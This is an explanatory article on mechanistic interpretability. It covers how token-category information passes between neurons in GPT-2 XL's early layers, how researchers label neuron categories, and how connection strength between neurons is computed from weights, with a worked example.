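# How information about token categories passes between transformer layers through individual neurons

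## Neurons, layers and token categories in a transformer

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most large language models. It reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The computation runs through a stack of layers, each with thousands of small units called neurons. A neuron has one number, its activation, at each token of the text. For some neurons, that number is high on a recognisable group of tokens, such as legal words, plural nouns, or tokens that contain the letters "be", and low on nearly all others. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies which computations a trained network performs, have asked whether a neuron in a later layer can respond to such a group, or part of it, because a neuron in an earlier layer did.

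The closest studies of this use GPT-2 XL, the largest of the four GPT-2 models that OpenAI presented in 2019 in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues). It has 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, but its weights are public. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* added explanations of all 307,200 neurons, written by GPT-4. Partly because that data existed, Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues (2025) chose GPT-2 XL for *How Do Artificial Intelligences Think?*, their study of how token groups form in the first two layers.

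### One token, one block

GPT-2 has a fixed vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its tokeniser uses byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges sequences that often occur together, so a common word ends up as one token and a rare word as several. "Court" with a space before it is a different token from "Court" without one. Capital letters also produce separate tokens, so a common word often has four versions, as *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) points out. Lists of the tokens that activate a neuron can therefore look repetitive.

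To process the token "court" in "She booked the tennis court", the model first looks up the token's embedding in a table. The embedding is a vector, which has 1,600 numbers in GPT-2 XL. The model then adds another vector for the token's position in the text. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. Each token has its own residual stream, which is a running total that every later part of the model adds to.

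GPT-2 XL then applies 48 blocks in turn. These are its layers, numbered 0 to 47, and each makes two additions to the running total. Attention makes one of them, by moving information between positions. At "court" it can bring in something from "tennis", after which the residual stream at "court" differs from what it would be in a sentence about a trial. The MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron, also known as the feed-forward layer) makes the other. The neurons are here, and they work on each position separately. With h for the residual stream,

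$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}_1(h)), \qquad h'' = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}_2(h'))$$

LN stands for layer normalisation, a rescaling step in front of both parts. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, write it as

$$\mathrm{LN}(h) = \frac{h - m(h)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(h)+\epsilon}} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

Layer normalization subtracts the mean of the 1,600 numbers, divides by their standard deviation (ε is a small constant), multiplies each number by its own learned gain γ and adds a learned bias β. It applies only to the copy of the running total that goes into attention or the MLP, so the running total itself doesn't change.

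### What a neuron consists of

In each layer of GPT-2 XL the normalised vector, x, goes to 6,400 neurons in parallel. Neuron i has a read vector r, made up of 1,600 input weights, and a bias b. The model takes the dot product of the read vector with x, which is large when the two point in a similar direction, adds the bias, and puts the result through an activation function. The output is the activation a. The model then multiplies the neuron's write vector w, another 1,600 weights, by that activation and adds the product to the residual stream:

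$$a_i = \mathrm{GELU}(r_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{6400} a_i\, w_i + b_{\mathrm{out}}$$

"Reading" and "writing" are the field's shorthand for these multiplications.

The Gaussian error linear unit (GELU) maps an input z to zΦ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. An input of 2 gives 1.95 and an input of −2 gives −0.05. So a neuron with a strongly negative input writes almost nothing, while one with a large positive input writes its vector nearly in proportion to that input. GELU's minimum is about −0.17, so a GPT-2 neuron can also write a small negative multiple of its vector.

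The model has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each, or 307,200 neurons in total. Their read and write vectors contain about 983 million weights, nearly two thirds of the model's total. The architecture doesn't require a neuron's read and write vectors to be similar, so the direction that activates a neuron can be entirely different from the direction it adds to the residual stream.

Read vectors are easiest to picture in the first layer, where only one attention step has changed the embedding. *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (2024) describes an attempt to rebuild some of them as sums of word embeddings. The sums had to be unweighted, because a weighted sum of enough embeddings can match any vector. The method added one embedding at a time for as long as the match improved. For neuron 1844, the sum reached a cosine similarity of 0.69 with the real weights, where 1 means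 the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Neuron 20 reached 0.73, with tokens loosely connected to "maintaining", including "Nevertheless" and "Storage". Picking the best matches from a whole vocabulary makes high similarity easier to reach, so these two neurons are better treated as illustrations of what a read vector can look like than as typical cases.

### No wire from neuron to neuron

Neurons in different layers of GPT-2 are connected through the residual stream, not directly as in textbook diagrams of neural networks. A source neuron in layer 0 adds a vector to the residual stream. The activation of a target neuron in layer 1 depends on the normalised total, which by then includes the embedding, the position vector, the attention outputs of both blocks and the contributions of all 6,400 neurons in layer 0. The source affects the target only to the extent that its write vector has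 a component along the target's read vector.

Suppose a source neuron has an activation of 3 on "court", and the dot product of its write vector with the target neuron's read vector is 0.2. Ignoring layer normalisation, the source adds 0.6 to the target's input. Another source with the same activation and a dot product of −0.2 would cancel this contribution. Connection strength is this dot product, including the layer-normalisation gain between the two neurons.

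*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes transformers in general this way. Because components only add to the stream, multiplying one layer's output weights by a later layer's input weights gives "virtual weights" between the two, however many layers separate them. Layer 0 can therefore pass information directly to layer 40, provided nothing in between cancels what it wrote. Neurons in the same layer cannot pass information to each other, because they all compute from the same input, which leaves about 46 billion possible source–target pairs in GPT-2 XL. A neuron's contribution also stays at its own token, so one made at "court" can affect the processing of the next word only through attention, which may transform it.

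*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) isolates the mechanism by adding a single layer-10 neuron's read vector, scaled by the gain, to the residual stream at layer 8. The neuron's activation rose by 24.1 standard deviations, and "around", the word its write vector promotes, moved up from rank 1,116 to 32 among the model's predictions. Switching the neuron off removed 90 percent of the effect; across the twelve neurons tested, the figure was 86 percent. A vector in the right direction is therefore enough to produce the effect, whatever its source. Because the vector was added artificially, the experiment does not show how often trained neurons write in directions that later neurons read.

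Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, measures alignment between neurons in GPT-2 small. Most of the model's 620 million neuron pairs align no better than random vectors would, but 140,927 of them, roughly one in 4,400, have an absolute cosine of at least 0.2. If all the pairs were random, about 14 would. Wang calls pairs with an absolute cosine of at least 0.5 "wires", a metaphor for aligned vectors. On ordinary text, the activations of wired pairs have a median absolute correlation of 0.31, against 0.03 for random pairs. Because the threshold ignores the cosine's sign, some wires will be inhibitory, meaning that the source pushes the target's activation down.

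The 6,400 write vectors of one layer share the stream's 1,600 dimensions, so they cannot all be at right angles, and a target's input will contain small amounts from many unrelated neurons. Elhage and colleagues also suspected that some neurons do a sort of clean-up by writing the negative of what they read. Gurnee and colleagues later found that almost all neurons that activate very frequently have read and write vectors in nearly opposite directions, mostly in the first quarter of the network. They say they do not fully understand this result.

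Layer normalisation is a further complication because its divisor depends on the entire stream. Stolfo and colleagues studied last-layer neurons with large write vectors that barely favour any token over another. These neurons act mainly by changing the divisor, which scales all the model's output scores together and so changes its confidence. A product of write and read weights misses such effects. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) states that these products describe a path linearly only if nothing nonlinear acts on the stream between the write and the read.

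### Token categories

A token category is the group of tokens that strongly activate a neuron. Pichat and colleagues borrow from fuzzy logic the idea that an element can belong to a set to a greater or lesser degree. A token's activation measures how far it belongs to the neuron's category, and a threshold sets the category's boundary. In practice, they use a token's average activation. *Neuropsychology of AI* (2024), from the same group, takes the 100 tokens with the highest averages on each neuron, on the grounds that the most extreme activations alone would show too narrow a slice of the category. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024) treats average activation as a good measure of membership.

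A neuron's activation on a token depends on the surrounding text, and averaging hides this variation, as the group acknowledges. A neuron that responds to legal words might be very active on "court" in a trial report and inactive on "court" in an article about tennis, but the average combines the two.

A category can be based on meaning, as with "court", "plaintiff" and "statute". Gurnee and colleagues found neurons for such categories in GPT-2 medium, including separate ones for places in Canada, Japan and Latin America. A category can also be grammatical. Plural nouns such as "laws", "dogs" and "children" share neither a topic nor an ending, yet the same study found neurons that activate selectively for plurals, and others for negation or verb forms. Categories can also be based on spelling, which would group "be", "bee" and "maybe" regardless of meaning. For 18 of the 26 letters, Gurnee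 and colleagues found neurons that activate most on the letter by itself and next most on tokens that begin with it.

Tokens do not always fit neatly into one category. "Laws", for example, is both a legal term and a plural. Pichat and colleagues group "be" and "bee" by sound, together with "Eve" and "ea", though a text model has no access to sound and the first two could equally be grouped by spelling. They also report tokens with no visible link, such as "manager" and "ID", feeding the same neuron. A neuron that responds to several unrelated groups is called polysemantic. Other neurons have no useful token category. Gurnee and colleagues describe neurons whose activation depends on the previous token or on the position in the text.

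The kinds of neuron are also unevenly spread across the layers. Gurnee and colleagues studied neurons that recur when the same model is trained again from a different random start. They found that the most common type responds to one particular word or word-piece, and that these neurons are mainly in the first two layers, which are the layers the GPT-2 XL studies cover. A category that passes from layer 0 to layer 1 may therefore often be closer to a list of spellings than to a concept.

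### Where the question comes from

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) introduced the view of a neuron as a pattern paired with a content in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They call the read vector a key, which detects a pattern in the text, and the write vector the value stored under that key. They sampled ten neurons from each layer of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, collected the 25 text fragments that activated each one most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average. Most patterns in layers 1 to 9 were shallow, such as fragments ending in the same word. Topics such as television shows became more common in the upper layers.

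The values were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues used each write vector to rank the vocabulary, then checked whether the top token matched the word that followed the text fragment that most strongly activated the neuron. In the upper layers, they matched up to 3.5 percent of the time, far above the 0.0004 percent expected by chance. In layers 1 to 10, they almost never matched. Geva and colleagues suggest that the lower layers may not use the same vector space as the output. If so, a low-layer neuron's write vector may mainly affect later components, long before the model predicts a word.

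Elhage and colleagues (2021) described the residual stream as a route for information between layers, although they studied models without MLP blocks and reported much less success with neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still describes transformers in terms of this shared stream. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) supports the older view of MLP layers as key-value memories. Researchers have also returned to tracing individual neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about a hundred neurons are enough to control whether Meta's Llama 3.1 8B matches a verb to its subject.

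Together, the two accounts show how category information could pass from one neuron to another. A layer-0 neuron that is active on legal words adds its write vector at each of them, and a layer-1 neuron whose read vector aligns with that vector becomes more active at the same words. *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (2025), also from the Pichat group, studies whether this happens by examining the core tokens that a layer-1 neuron shares with the ten layer-0 neurons most strongly connected to it.

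Two neurons can share tokens without either feeding the other, since both may simply respond to the embedding. Wang found that neurons in every layer of GPT-2 small align with the embedding more than chance would predict, and increasingly so with depth. The share of neurons aligned above chance, minus the share below, rises from 8 percentage points in layer 0 to 88 in layer 11. Pichat and colleagues model a neuron's input as a weighted sum over the neurons of the previous layer, which leaves out the embedding and attention. A legal-words neuron in layer 1 could get its whole category from those omitted inputs and still share most of its tokens with a legal-words neuron in layer 0.

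## Finding out which token category a neuron carries

To show that a layer-1 neuron gets information about legal words from a layer-0 neuron, researchers first have to establish that both neurons respond to legal words. They usually run a large body of text through the model, record the neuron's activation at every token, rank tokens or passages by activation, propose a label that fits the top of the ranking, and test the label on text the labeller has not seen. The first two steps are routine, but the last three involve choices that can change which label a neuron gets.

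### Single activations or averages

One option is to rank passages by the neuron's highest single activation in each. The labeller then sees every activating token in context, which matters because some neurons respond to a token only in certain contexts. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* lists several such neurons that OpenAI found in GPT-2 XL. One is active on "together" only after "get". Another responds to "had" in sentences about what might have happened, and a third responds to a break in a sequence, such as 1, 2, 3, 5.

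The other option is to rank tokens by their average activation. For neuron i and token t, the average is

$$\bar{a}_i(t) = \frac{1}{|P_t|} \sum_{p \in P_t} a_i(p)$$

where P_t is the set of all positions at which t occurs in the text. The 100 tokens with the highest averages are the Pichat group's core tokens.

Averaging can keep a neuron's main pattern off its list of core tokens. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 on "together" after "get" and 0 on it everywhere else, and one "together" in twenty follows "get". Its average on "together" is then 0.3. The core tokens that *Neuropsychology of AI* gives as examples have averages of roughly 1 to 3.5, so "together" would probably miss the list, and the list would consist of tokens that have little to do with the neuron's main pattern. Averaging doesn't cause this problem for tokens with only one typical context, such as "Kinderg", a piece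 of "kindergarten" that is among the core tokens of one layer-1 neuron. *Neuropsychology of AI* still gives the weaker influence of context as one reason to use averages.

The length of the list also affects the label. Every neuron's list has 100 tokens, about 0.2 percent of GPT-2's vocabulary, however broad its category is. If a neuron responds to a single word, the four versions of that word fill four places and the next-ranked tokens fill the other 96. This is a concern in layers 0 and 1, where Gurnee and colleagues found most of their single-word neurons. If a neuron responds to plural nouns, 100 tokens are a small sample of the category. A list of ten would suit the single-word neuron better, but ten plurals could easily share a topic by chance and lead to the wrong label.

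OpenAI tried different amounts of evidence and got the best labels from the five passages with the highest activations. More passages did not help much, and passages with lower activations made the scores worse. These results are compatible with the Pichat group's objection that the top activations show too little of the category. A short label fits the highest activations more easily than the lower ones, but a researcher who wants to know what a neuron passes on needs to know about both.

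### GPT-4 as the labeller

GPT-2 XL has almost 2,000 times as many neurons as Geva and colleagues' graduate students had examined, so OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain them. The team ran random 64-token sequences from internet text through GPT-2 XL and recorded every neuron's activation at each token. They then gave GPT-4 the five sequences that most strongly activated a neuron, with the activations marked, along with some worked examples, and GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. OpenAI calls GPT-2 XL the "subject model" and GPT-4 the "explainer", and Atkinson and Feucht (2024) use the same terms in *Automated Interpretability*, their class notes on the method.

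To score an explanation, the team used GPT-4 again, this time as a simulator. GPT-4 received the explanation and a text, but not the activations, and predicted the neuron's activation at each token. The closer the predictions were to the real activations, the higher the score. This is a sensible test because a vague explanation such as "words in formal writing" gives the simulator very little information for predicting the activations.

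Most of the explanations scored poorly. According to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI*, the average score was 0.15, and only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons scored above 0.8. Scores fell with depth, so the first two layers were among the easier ones to explain. A typical fault was naming too general a category for the tokens. Explanations by human contractors also scored low, though OpenAI reports that they were better than GPT-4's. More capable explainer models raised the average, as did training the subject model with a different activation function.

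A low score is hard to interpret by itself. The label may be wrong, the neuron may have no pattern that can be described in a sentence, or the simulator may be applying a correct label badly.

OpenAI released the explanations and scores for every neuron, along with activation data and connection weights between neurons. The Pichat group builds its own categories from the activation data, so the poor quality of GPT-4's explanations does not affect the core tokens.

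### Neurons with several categories

One label is often not enough to describe a neuron. The core tokens of neuron 113 in layer 1 of GPT-2 XL include "whiskey", "tobacco", "nicotine", "cocoa" and "vanilla", but also "Finland", "Denmark", "Croatia" and "Hungary", as well as "Cinderella" and "Gentleman". A labeller could choose "indulgences" or "European countries", but either label would leave out much of the list.

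Neurons like this are polysemantic. The usual explanation is that a model has to distinguish far more things than it has neurons. Two groups of tokens that rarely occur together can share a neuron with little confusion, because the other active neurons show which group is present. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) gives an example from Google's Gemma 3 4B. When the model translates the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 represent "red" in combination, and no neuron dedicated to red is active in that layer.

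OpenAI raised another possibility, that some neurons respond to a single concept for which people have no word. *Neuropsychology of AI* goes further and suggests that "polysemantic" may only describe how the category looks to a human. This seems hard to rule out for neuron 113. It makes little practical difference for labelling, since a concept without a name has to be labelled with a list of its parts anyway.

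Recent labelling methods therefore allow several labels per neuron. In 2024, Choi and colleagues had extended OpenAI's approach to a catalogue of descriptions for a whole newer model, still with one description per neuron. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, divide the work among several language-model agents:

1. A hypothesis agent reads the passages with the highest activations and writes down every pattern that might explain them.
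2. A decomposition agent splits this text into single conditions, such as "activates on the symbol #".
3. A clustering agent groups conditions with similar meanings and picks one from each group.
4. A refinement agent rewrites each of these for up to five rounds. It proposes eight candidates per round and keeps the one with the best score.

The score follows OpenAI's idea. A simulator, here a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, predicts the activations on held-out text from the explanation E, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real values:

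$$\mathrm{Score}(E, D) = \mathrm{Corr}\big(\hat{a}(x \mid E),\, a(x)\big)_{x \in D}$$

Liu and colleagues tested 200 frequently active neurons in each of four layers of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. Average scores by layer ranged from 0.39 to 0.66, compared with 0.33 to 0.60 without the refinement agent. These scores are much higher than OpenAI's 0.15, but the models, neurons, texts and simulators are all different, so the gap is weak evidence of progress. The paper measures NeuronScope only against a reduced version of itself and gives only side-by-side examples for other methods. Picking the best of up to 40 candidates also raises a score somewhat by luck, unless the final score is measured on text that wasn't used to pick the candidate.

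The method found about five labels per neuron in Llama and a little over two in the other models. Labels for the same neuron can overlap, so these are not counts of unrelated categories. For neuron 12085 in layer 5 of Llama, the three labels are the token "Rolla" (a town in Missouri), towns known for an institution, and towns anywhere in the world. Each category roughly contains the one before it. The pipeline can also drop a category. The first raw explanation of neuron 8893 concerns words such as "calculate" and "compute", but none of the neuron's six final labels mentions them.

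### Whether activation level separates the groups

If a neuron responds to both countries and indulgences, its activation might still be higher for one group than for the other. A later neuron could then pick out that group by responding only when the activation is above a certain level. The Pichat group has looked for such a relation between activation and category in all 12,800 neurons of the first two layers of GPT-2 XL.

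The first test, in *Neuropsychology of AI*, sorted each neuron's 100 core tokens by average activation. It then measured the cosine similarity between each token's embedding and that of the next token on the list, as a stand-in for similarity of meaning. The average was 0.38 in layer 0 and 0.42 in layer 1. Pairs whose activations were equal to two decimal places were no more similar, at 0.375 and 0.406. On neuron 113, for instance, "tobacco" and "Croatia" have the same average activation, and so do "Denmark" and "vanilla".

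The group calls a similarity of 0.38 low because the scale goes up to 1. The average for random pairs of tokens would be a better baseline, since even unrelated tokens can have fairly similar embeddings. The results also depend on which embeddings are used. One of the group's criteria compares equal-activation pairs with the neuron's most similar pair. With GPT-2 XL's own embeddings, 81 percent of layer-0 neurons meet it, but with three other embedding models only 3 to 15 percent do. A more robust finding is that tokens with equal activations are no more alike than other neighbours on the list.

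*Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* then compared the average similarity of the 21 neighbouring pairs with the lowest activations with that of the 21 with the highest. It was 0.364 for the lowest and 0.417 for the highest in layer 0, and 0.393 and 0.459 in layer 1. Similarity was higher in the high-activation pairs for about four neurons in five, but the difference was statistically significant in only 30 percent of them in layer 0 and 37 percent in layer 1.

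The second main test is in *Intra-neuronal attention within language models* (Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues, 2025). "Attention" in the title refers to a neuron's supposed ability to mark off part of its own category by activation level, not to the transformer's attention mechanism.

The study grouped each neuron's core tokens by meaning, using five clusters of tokens with similar embeddings, then tested whether activation differed between clusters. It included only neurons with at least six tokens in every cluster, about 2,200 per layer. The clusters differed significantly in 21 percent of these neurons in layer 0 and 31 percent in layer 1. When GPT-4 sorted the tokens into clusters, the figures were 18 and 30 percent. The differences in activation were small. In layer 0, the lowest cluster averaged 1.71 and the highest 1.95.

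The clusters also overlapped heavily. The range between a cluster's lowest and highest activation contained 4.5 to 5 times as many tokens as the cluster itself, which is nearly the whole list when 100 tokens are split into five clusters. If five clusters of 20 tokens were scattered at random along the activation scale, the ratio would be about 4.6, so the observed overlap is close to what one would expect if activation were unrelated to meaning. This measure is crude, however, because a range depends only on a cluster's two most extreme tokens.

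Starting from activation, Pichat and colleagues cut each list into quarters and measured how similar the tokens within each quarter were:

| Quarter of core tokens, by activation | Layer 0 | Layer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.349 | 0.375 |
| Second | 0.354 | 0.383 |
| Third | 0.364 | 0.396 |
| Highest | 0.393 | 0.426 |

Similarity rises with activation, mostly in the top quarter. Pichat and colleagues call the relation "tenuous" and limit it to tokens with very high activations. Part of the rise could come from neurons that respond mainly to one word, since several versions of that word, such as "Rye" and "rye", would be at the top of the list.

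The group's explanation is that a neuron's category is a mixture of smaller categories that come from neurons in the previous layer. A token with a moderate activation would belong to one of these, while a token with a very high activation would belong to several at once, which leaves fewer possible meanings. That would produce the pattern in the table, but so would the repeated words, and none of these tests covers the previous layer. The tests do make it unlikely that a later neuron could isolate the countries on neuron 113 by activation level alone.

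### The top of the range and the rest

Core tokens are all near the top of a neuron's range, and even there they are mixed. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the top with a wider range in a newer model, using a test called a sort eval. A judge, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, sees ten passages that activate one neuron and ten that activate another, then decides which of the two neurons one more passage activates. The better the judge does over 500 trials, the more coherent and distinctive the neurons' passages are. Guessing would be right half the time.

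They chose the ten passages in two ways. One version used the ten with the highest activations. For the other, they sorted all the neuron's stored passages by activation, divided them into ten equal groups and drew one from each. They also ran both versions on the features of a transcoder, a separately trained network that imitates an MLP block with a larger set of units.

Neurons in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B scored about as well as the transcoder's features with the highest-activating passages, but their scores dropped noticeably more than the features' did with passages from the whole activation range. Someone who looks only at the top ten passages will therefore tend to think a neuron is more coherent than it is. This fits OpenAI's experience that lower activations made explanations worse, and supports the Pichat group's objection to labels based on five passages.

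The result may not transfer directly to the first layers of GPT-2 XL. It comes from layer 22 of Gemma's 34, and Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that early neurons may be more polysemantic. Unlike GPT-2's neurons, Gemma's can have large negative activations as well as large positive ones. The two often occur on different kinds of text, and the test treats them as separate units.

### Tokens that activate a neuron and tokens it promotes

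The tokens a neuron promotes as the model's next word may be quite different from those that activate it. A neuron in GPT-2 Large, the next size down from GPT-2 XL, is a clear example.

The choice between "a" and "an" depends on a word that the model has not produced yet. Given a prompt about picking an apple, GPT-2 Large assigns " an" (the token includes the space) a probability of 64 percent. If the prompt mentions a lemon instead, " a" becomes the top prediction. Researchers ran both prompts and copied activations from the apple run into the lemon run, one neuron at a time. Neuron 892 in layer 31 alone restored 50 percent of the difference between the scores of " an" and " a". Copying the entire MLP layer restored 49 percent, so the rest of the layer did not help on this prompt.

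This neuron is most active on tokens that come just before " an". In the apple prompt, that token is "picked". A list of its core tokens would probably mix verbs, prepositions and other words that often precede an article, and no one reading it would think of the label "an". The write vector shows the category much more clearly. To find the tokens a neuron promotes, researchers take the dot product of its write vector with each token's output vector. For neuron 892, " an" has the highest value, and "An" and other versions also have notably high values. In a test on about 10 million tokens of varied text, the model predicted " an" more often as the neuron's activation rose, and always predicted it at the highest activations.

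Not every neuron corresponds to a single token. Neuron 1921 in layer 28 looked like a neuron for " though", but its activation was a poor guide to whether the model would predict " though", because it also promotes " however".

The tokens a neuron promotes are a useful summary of its write vector in the last third of a model, but probably not in layers 0 and 1, given Geva and colleagues' results for lower layers. For an early neuron, it makes more sense to compare the write vector with the read vectors of later neurons.

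### Signs of a bad label

The most common fault is a label that is too broad. If the label is "legal words", the neuron should be active on "subpoena" and "plaintiff" even if neither word appeared in the passages the labeller read. If it is inactive on most such words, the real category is narrower, perhaps only words about courts. OpenAI applied this check by asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples to an explanation, measuring the neuron's activation on them and having GPT-4 revise the explanation. This raised the explanations' scores.

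A label can also be too narrow. The labeller can't detect this from the examples used to write the label, because the label fits all of them. If a neuron is labelled "courts" but passages from the middle of its activation range have nothing to do with courts, it carries at least one more category.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) combines the two checks. It treats a label as the claim that the neuron is active on all texts that refer to a concept and on no others, and counts the texts that break either part of this claim. Error rates were high for OpenAI's labels of GPT-2 XL neurons, even among those with the highest GPT-4 confidence.

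The choice of data can make a label misleading. If the label changes when the researcher swaps web text for chat logs or computer code, it reflects the text as much as the neuron. To check a list of core tokens, the researcher can divide the text in half, compute the averages separately and compare the two lists. Tokens that appear on only one list are probably there because of a few unusual passages. If a list has no visible theme, the neuron may be responding to the previous word or preparing for the next one, as neuron 892 does, and then no label for the tokens themselves will be right.

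The same 2023 paper also tested whether changing a labelled neuron's activation changes how the model handles the concept in the label, as it should if the neuron carries that concept. For the GPT-4 labels, these changes had little or no effect. A neuron can be active on legal words while the model relies on other neurons to process them.

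## Measuring how strongly one neuron feeds another

If a neuron in layer 0 of GPT-2 XL and a neuron in layer 1 both respond to legal words, the next step is to measure how strongly the first feeds the second. A researcher can calculate this from the model's weights, which are fixed after training, without running any text through the model. This measures only the direct connection between the two neurons, and the layer-1 neuron has thousands of other inputs.

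### Deriving the formula

With w for the source's write vector, r for the target's read vector and γ for the gain of the layer normalisation in front of the target's MLP block, the connection strength is

$$c = w^\top \mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\, r = \sum_{k=1}^{1600} w_k\, \gamma_k\, r_k$$

The matrix diag(γ) has the gains on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so it multiplies each of the 1,600 numbers by its own gain. OpenAI defined the connections between GPT-2 neurons this way in its 2023 data release. For each neuron, the release lists the earlier and later neurons with the most positive and most negative connections to it. *The Process of Categorical Clipping at the Core of the Genesis* (Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues, 2025) quotes the same formula and treats its results as the weights between one layer's neurons and the next. For a target neuron in layer 1, all earlier neurons are in layer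 0, so every neuron on OpenAI's list of its strongest earlier connections is a possible direct source.

The formula follows from the definition of layer normalisation. Let h be the residual stream just before the target's MLP block, and let s be the square root of Var(h) + ε, which is the token's normalisation scale. Multiplying the stream by the gain and then taking the dot product with r gives the same number as a dot product with the gain-adjusted read vector, γ⊙r. The target's input, before its activation function, is therefore

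$$z = \frac{1}{s}\,\big(h - m(h)\mathbf{1}\big)\cdot(\gamma \odot r) \;+\; \beta\cdot r + b$$

where **1** is a vector of ones. The stream is a sum, and the mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so each vector that an earlier part of the model added to the stream makes its own contribution to z. The source added its activation a times its write vector w. It contributes

$$\frac{a}{s}\,\big(w - m(w)\mathbf{1}\big)\cdot(\gamma\odot r) = \frac{a\,c}{s}$$

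The equality holds if the write vector is centred, meaning that its 1,600 numbers average zero. If they don't, the researcher should subtract their mean before computing c. This doesn't change the model's behaviour, because layer normalisation removes the mean anyway. OpenAI's formula doesn't subtract the mean, so it can misstate the source's real effect when the write vector's mean isn't zero.

The scale s is the same for every contribution at a given token, so it doesn't affect which source contributes most there. It differs between tokens, so the same source activation can have a larger effect at one token than at another. The product ac/s is the source's share of the sum, but removing the source would also change s and therefore every other share.

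The connection strength c is computed from the weights alone, so errors in recorded activations do not affect it. In August 2023, OpenAI reported that it had run GPT-2 with a slightly different version of GELU from the original. In GPT-2 small, the median error in activations was 0.009, and one activation in a thousand was off by more than 0.17.

### What else reaches the target

For a neuron in layer 1, the full input is

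$$z = \frac{1}{s}\,(\gamma\odot r)\cdot\Big[\,e_{\mathrm{token}} + e_{\mathrm{position}} + A_0 + A_1 + \sum_{i=1}^{6400} a_i w_i + b_{\mathrm{out}}\Big] + \beta\cdot r + b$$

with every vector in the brackets centred. A₀ and A₁ are the outputs of the attention parts of layers 0 and 1, including their biases.

| Part of the input | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Token embedding | The token itself |
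| Position embedding | The token's place in the text |
| Attention output of layer 0 | The token and the text before it |
| Attention output of layer 1 | The same, plus whatever layer-0 neurons wrote at this token and earlier ones |
| 6,400 layer-0 neurons | The token, its position and the attention output of layer 0 |
| Biases | Nothing in the text, although the scale s divides some of them |

The connection strength describes one of the 6,400 neuron contributions. OpenAI's release also includes a weight between each token and each neuron, which uses the same formula with the token's embedding in place of the write vector. The two kinds of contribution are easy to compare because they use the same formula and are divided by the same scale. For example, if the weight from the embedding of "court" to a target is 0.5, the embedding contributes slightly less than the source in the earlier "court"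 example, which added 0.6.

The attention outputs are harder to calculate from weights because they change with the surrounding text. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) describes a partial solution for GPT-2 small. Certain first-layer attention heads (units that work in parallel within a layer) produce a roughly linear summary of the surrounding text, which MLP neurons then take as input. Estimating the heads' behaviour on a single "calibration text" made it possible to find context-sensitive neurons from the weights. One first-layer neuron distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. A neuron like this would be active on some occurrences of a word and not on others, and no connection to an earlier neuron would explain the difference.

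Attention also gives a source neuron indirect routes to the target. In GPT-2 medium, Gurnee and colleagues studied neurons that reduce the output of attention heads. A head can put nearly all its attention on the marker at the start of the text. For the median head, the vector it reads from this marker is 19.4 times smaller than its average for other tokens, so a head that attends almost entirely to the marker adds almost nothing to the stream. When they removed one layer-4 neuron's contribution from the input of a layer-5 head, the head paid less attention to the start marker and its output grew. A layer-0 neuron could affect a layer-1 neuron by reducing a layer-1 head's output in the same way, even if the connection strength between the two neurons were zero.

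### A worked example

A stream with three dimensions instead of 1,600 is enough to show how these parts combine. Two source neurons in layer 0 have write vectors A = (0.6, 0.2, −0.8) and B = (−0.1, 0.5, −0.4). Both are centred, since their numbers sum to zero. The gain is (1, 2, 1) and the target's read vector is (0.5, 0.4, −0.2), so the gain-adjusted read vector is (0.5, 0.8, −0.2). The connection strengths are

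$$c_A = 0.6(0.5) + 0.2(0.8) + (-0.8)(-0.2) = 0.62$$

$$c_B = -0.1(0.5) + 0.5(0.8) + (-0.4)(-0.2) = 0.43$$

The normalisation scale is 1, and the biases sum to −1.7. Source A is active on both "claim" and "patent", and source B is active only on "claim".

| Token | From A | From B | From the embedding | Biases | Target's input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "claim" (A = 2.0, B = 1.5) | 1.24 | 0.645 | 0 | −1.7 | 0.185 |
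| "patent" (A = 2.5, B = 0) | 1.55 | 0 | 0 | −1.7 | −0.15 |
| "patent" with direct embedding input | 1.55 | 0 | 0.5 | −1.7 | 0.35 |

Source A has the stronger connection to the target and is more active on "patent" than on "claim", but the target's input is above zero only on "claim". A's contribution is not enough without B's, and B is inactive on "patent". After GELU, the target's activation is about 0.11 on "claim" and −0.07 on "patent".

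In the last row, the embedding of "patent" adds 0.5 directly, and "patent" now activates the target more than "claim" does, although neither source neuron has changed. Without source A, the target's input on "patent" would be −1.2. Neither source A nor the embedding is enough by itself to put "patent" in the target's category.

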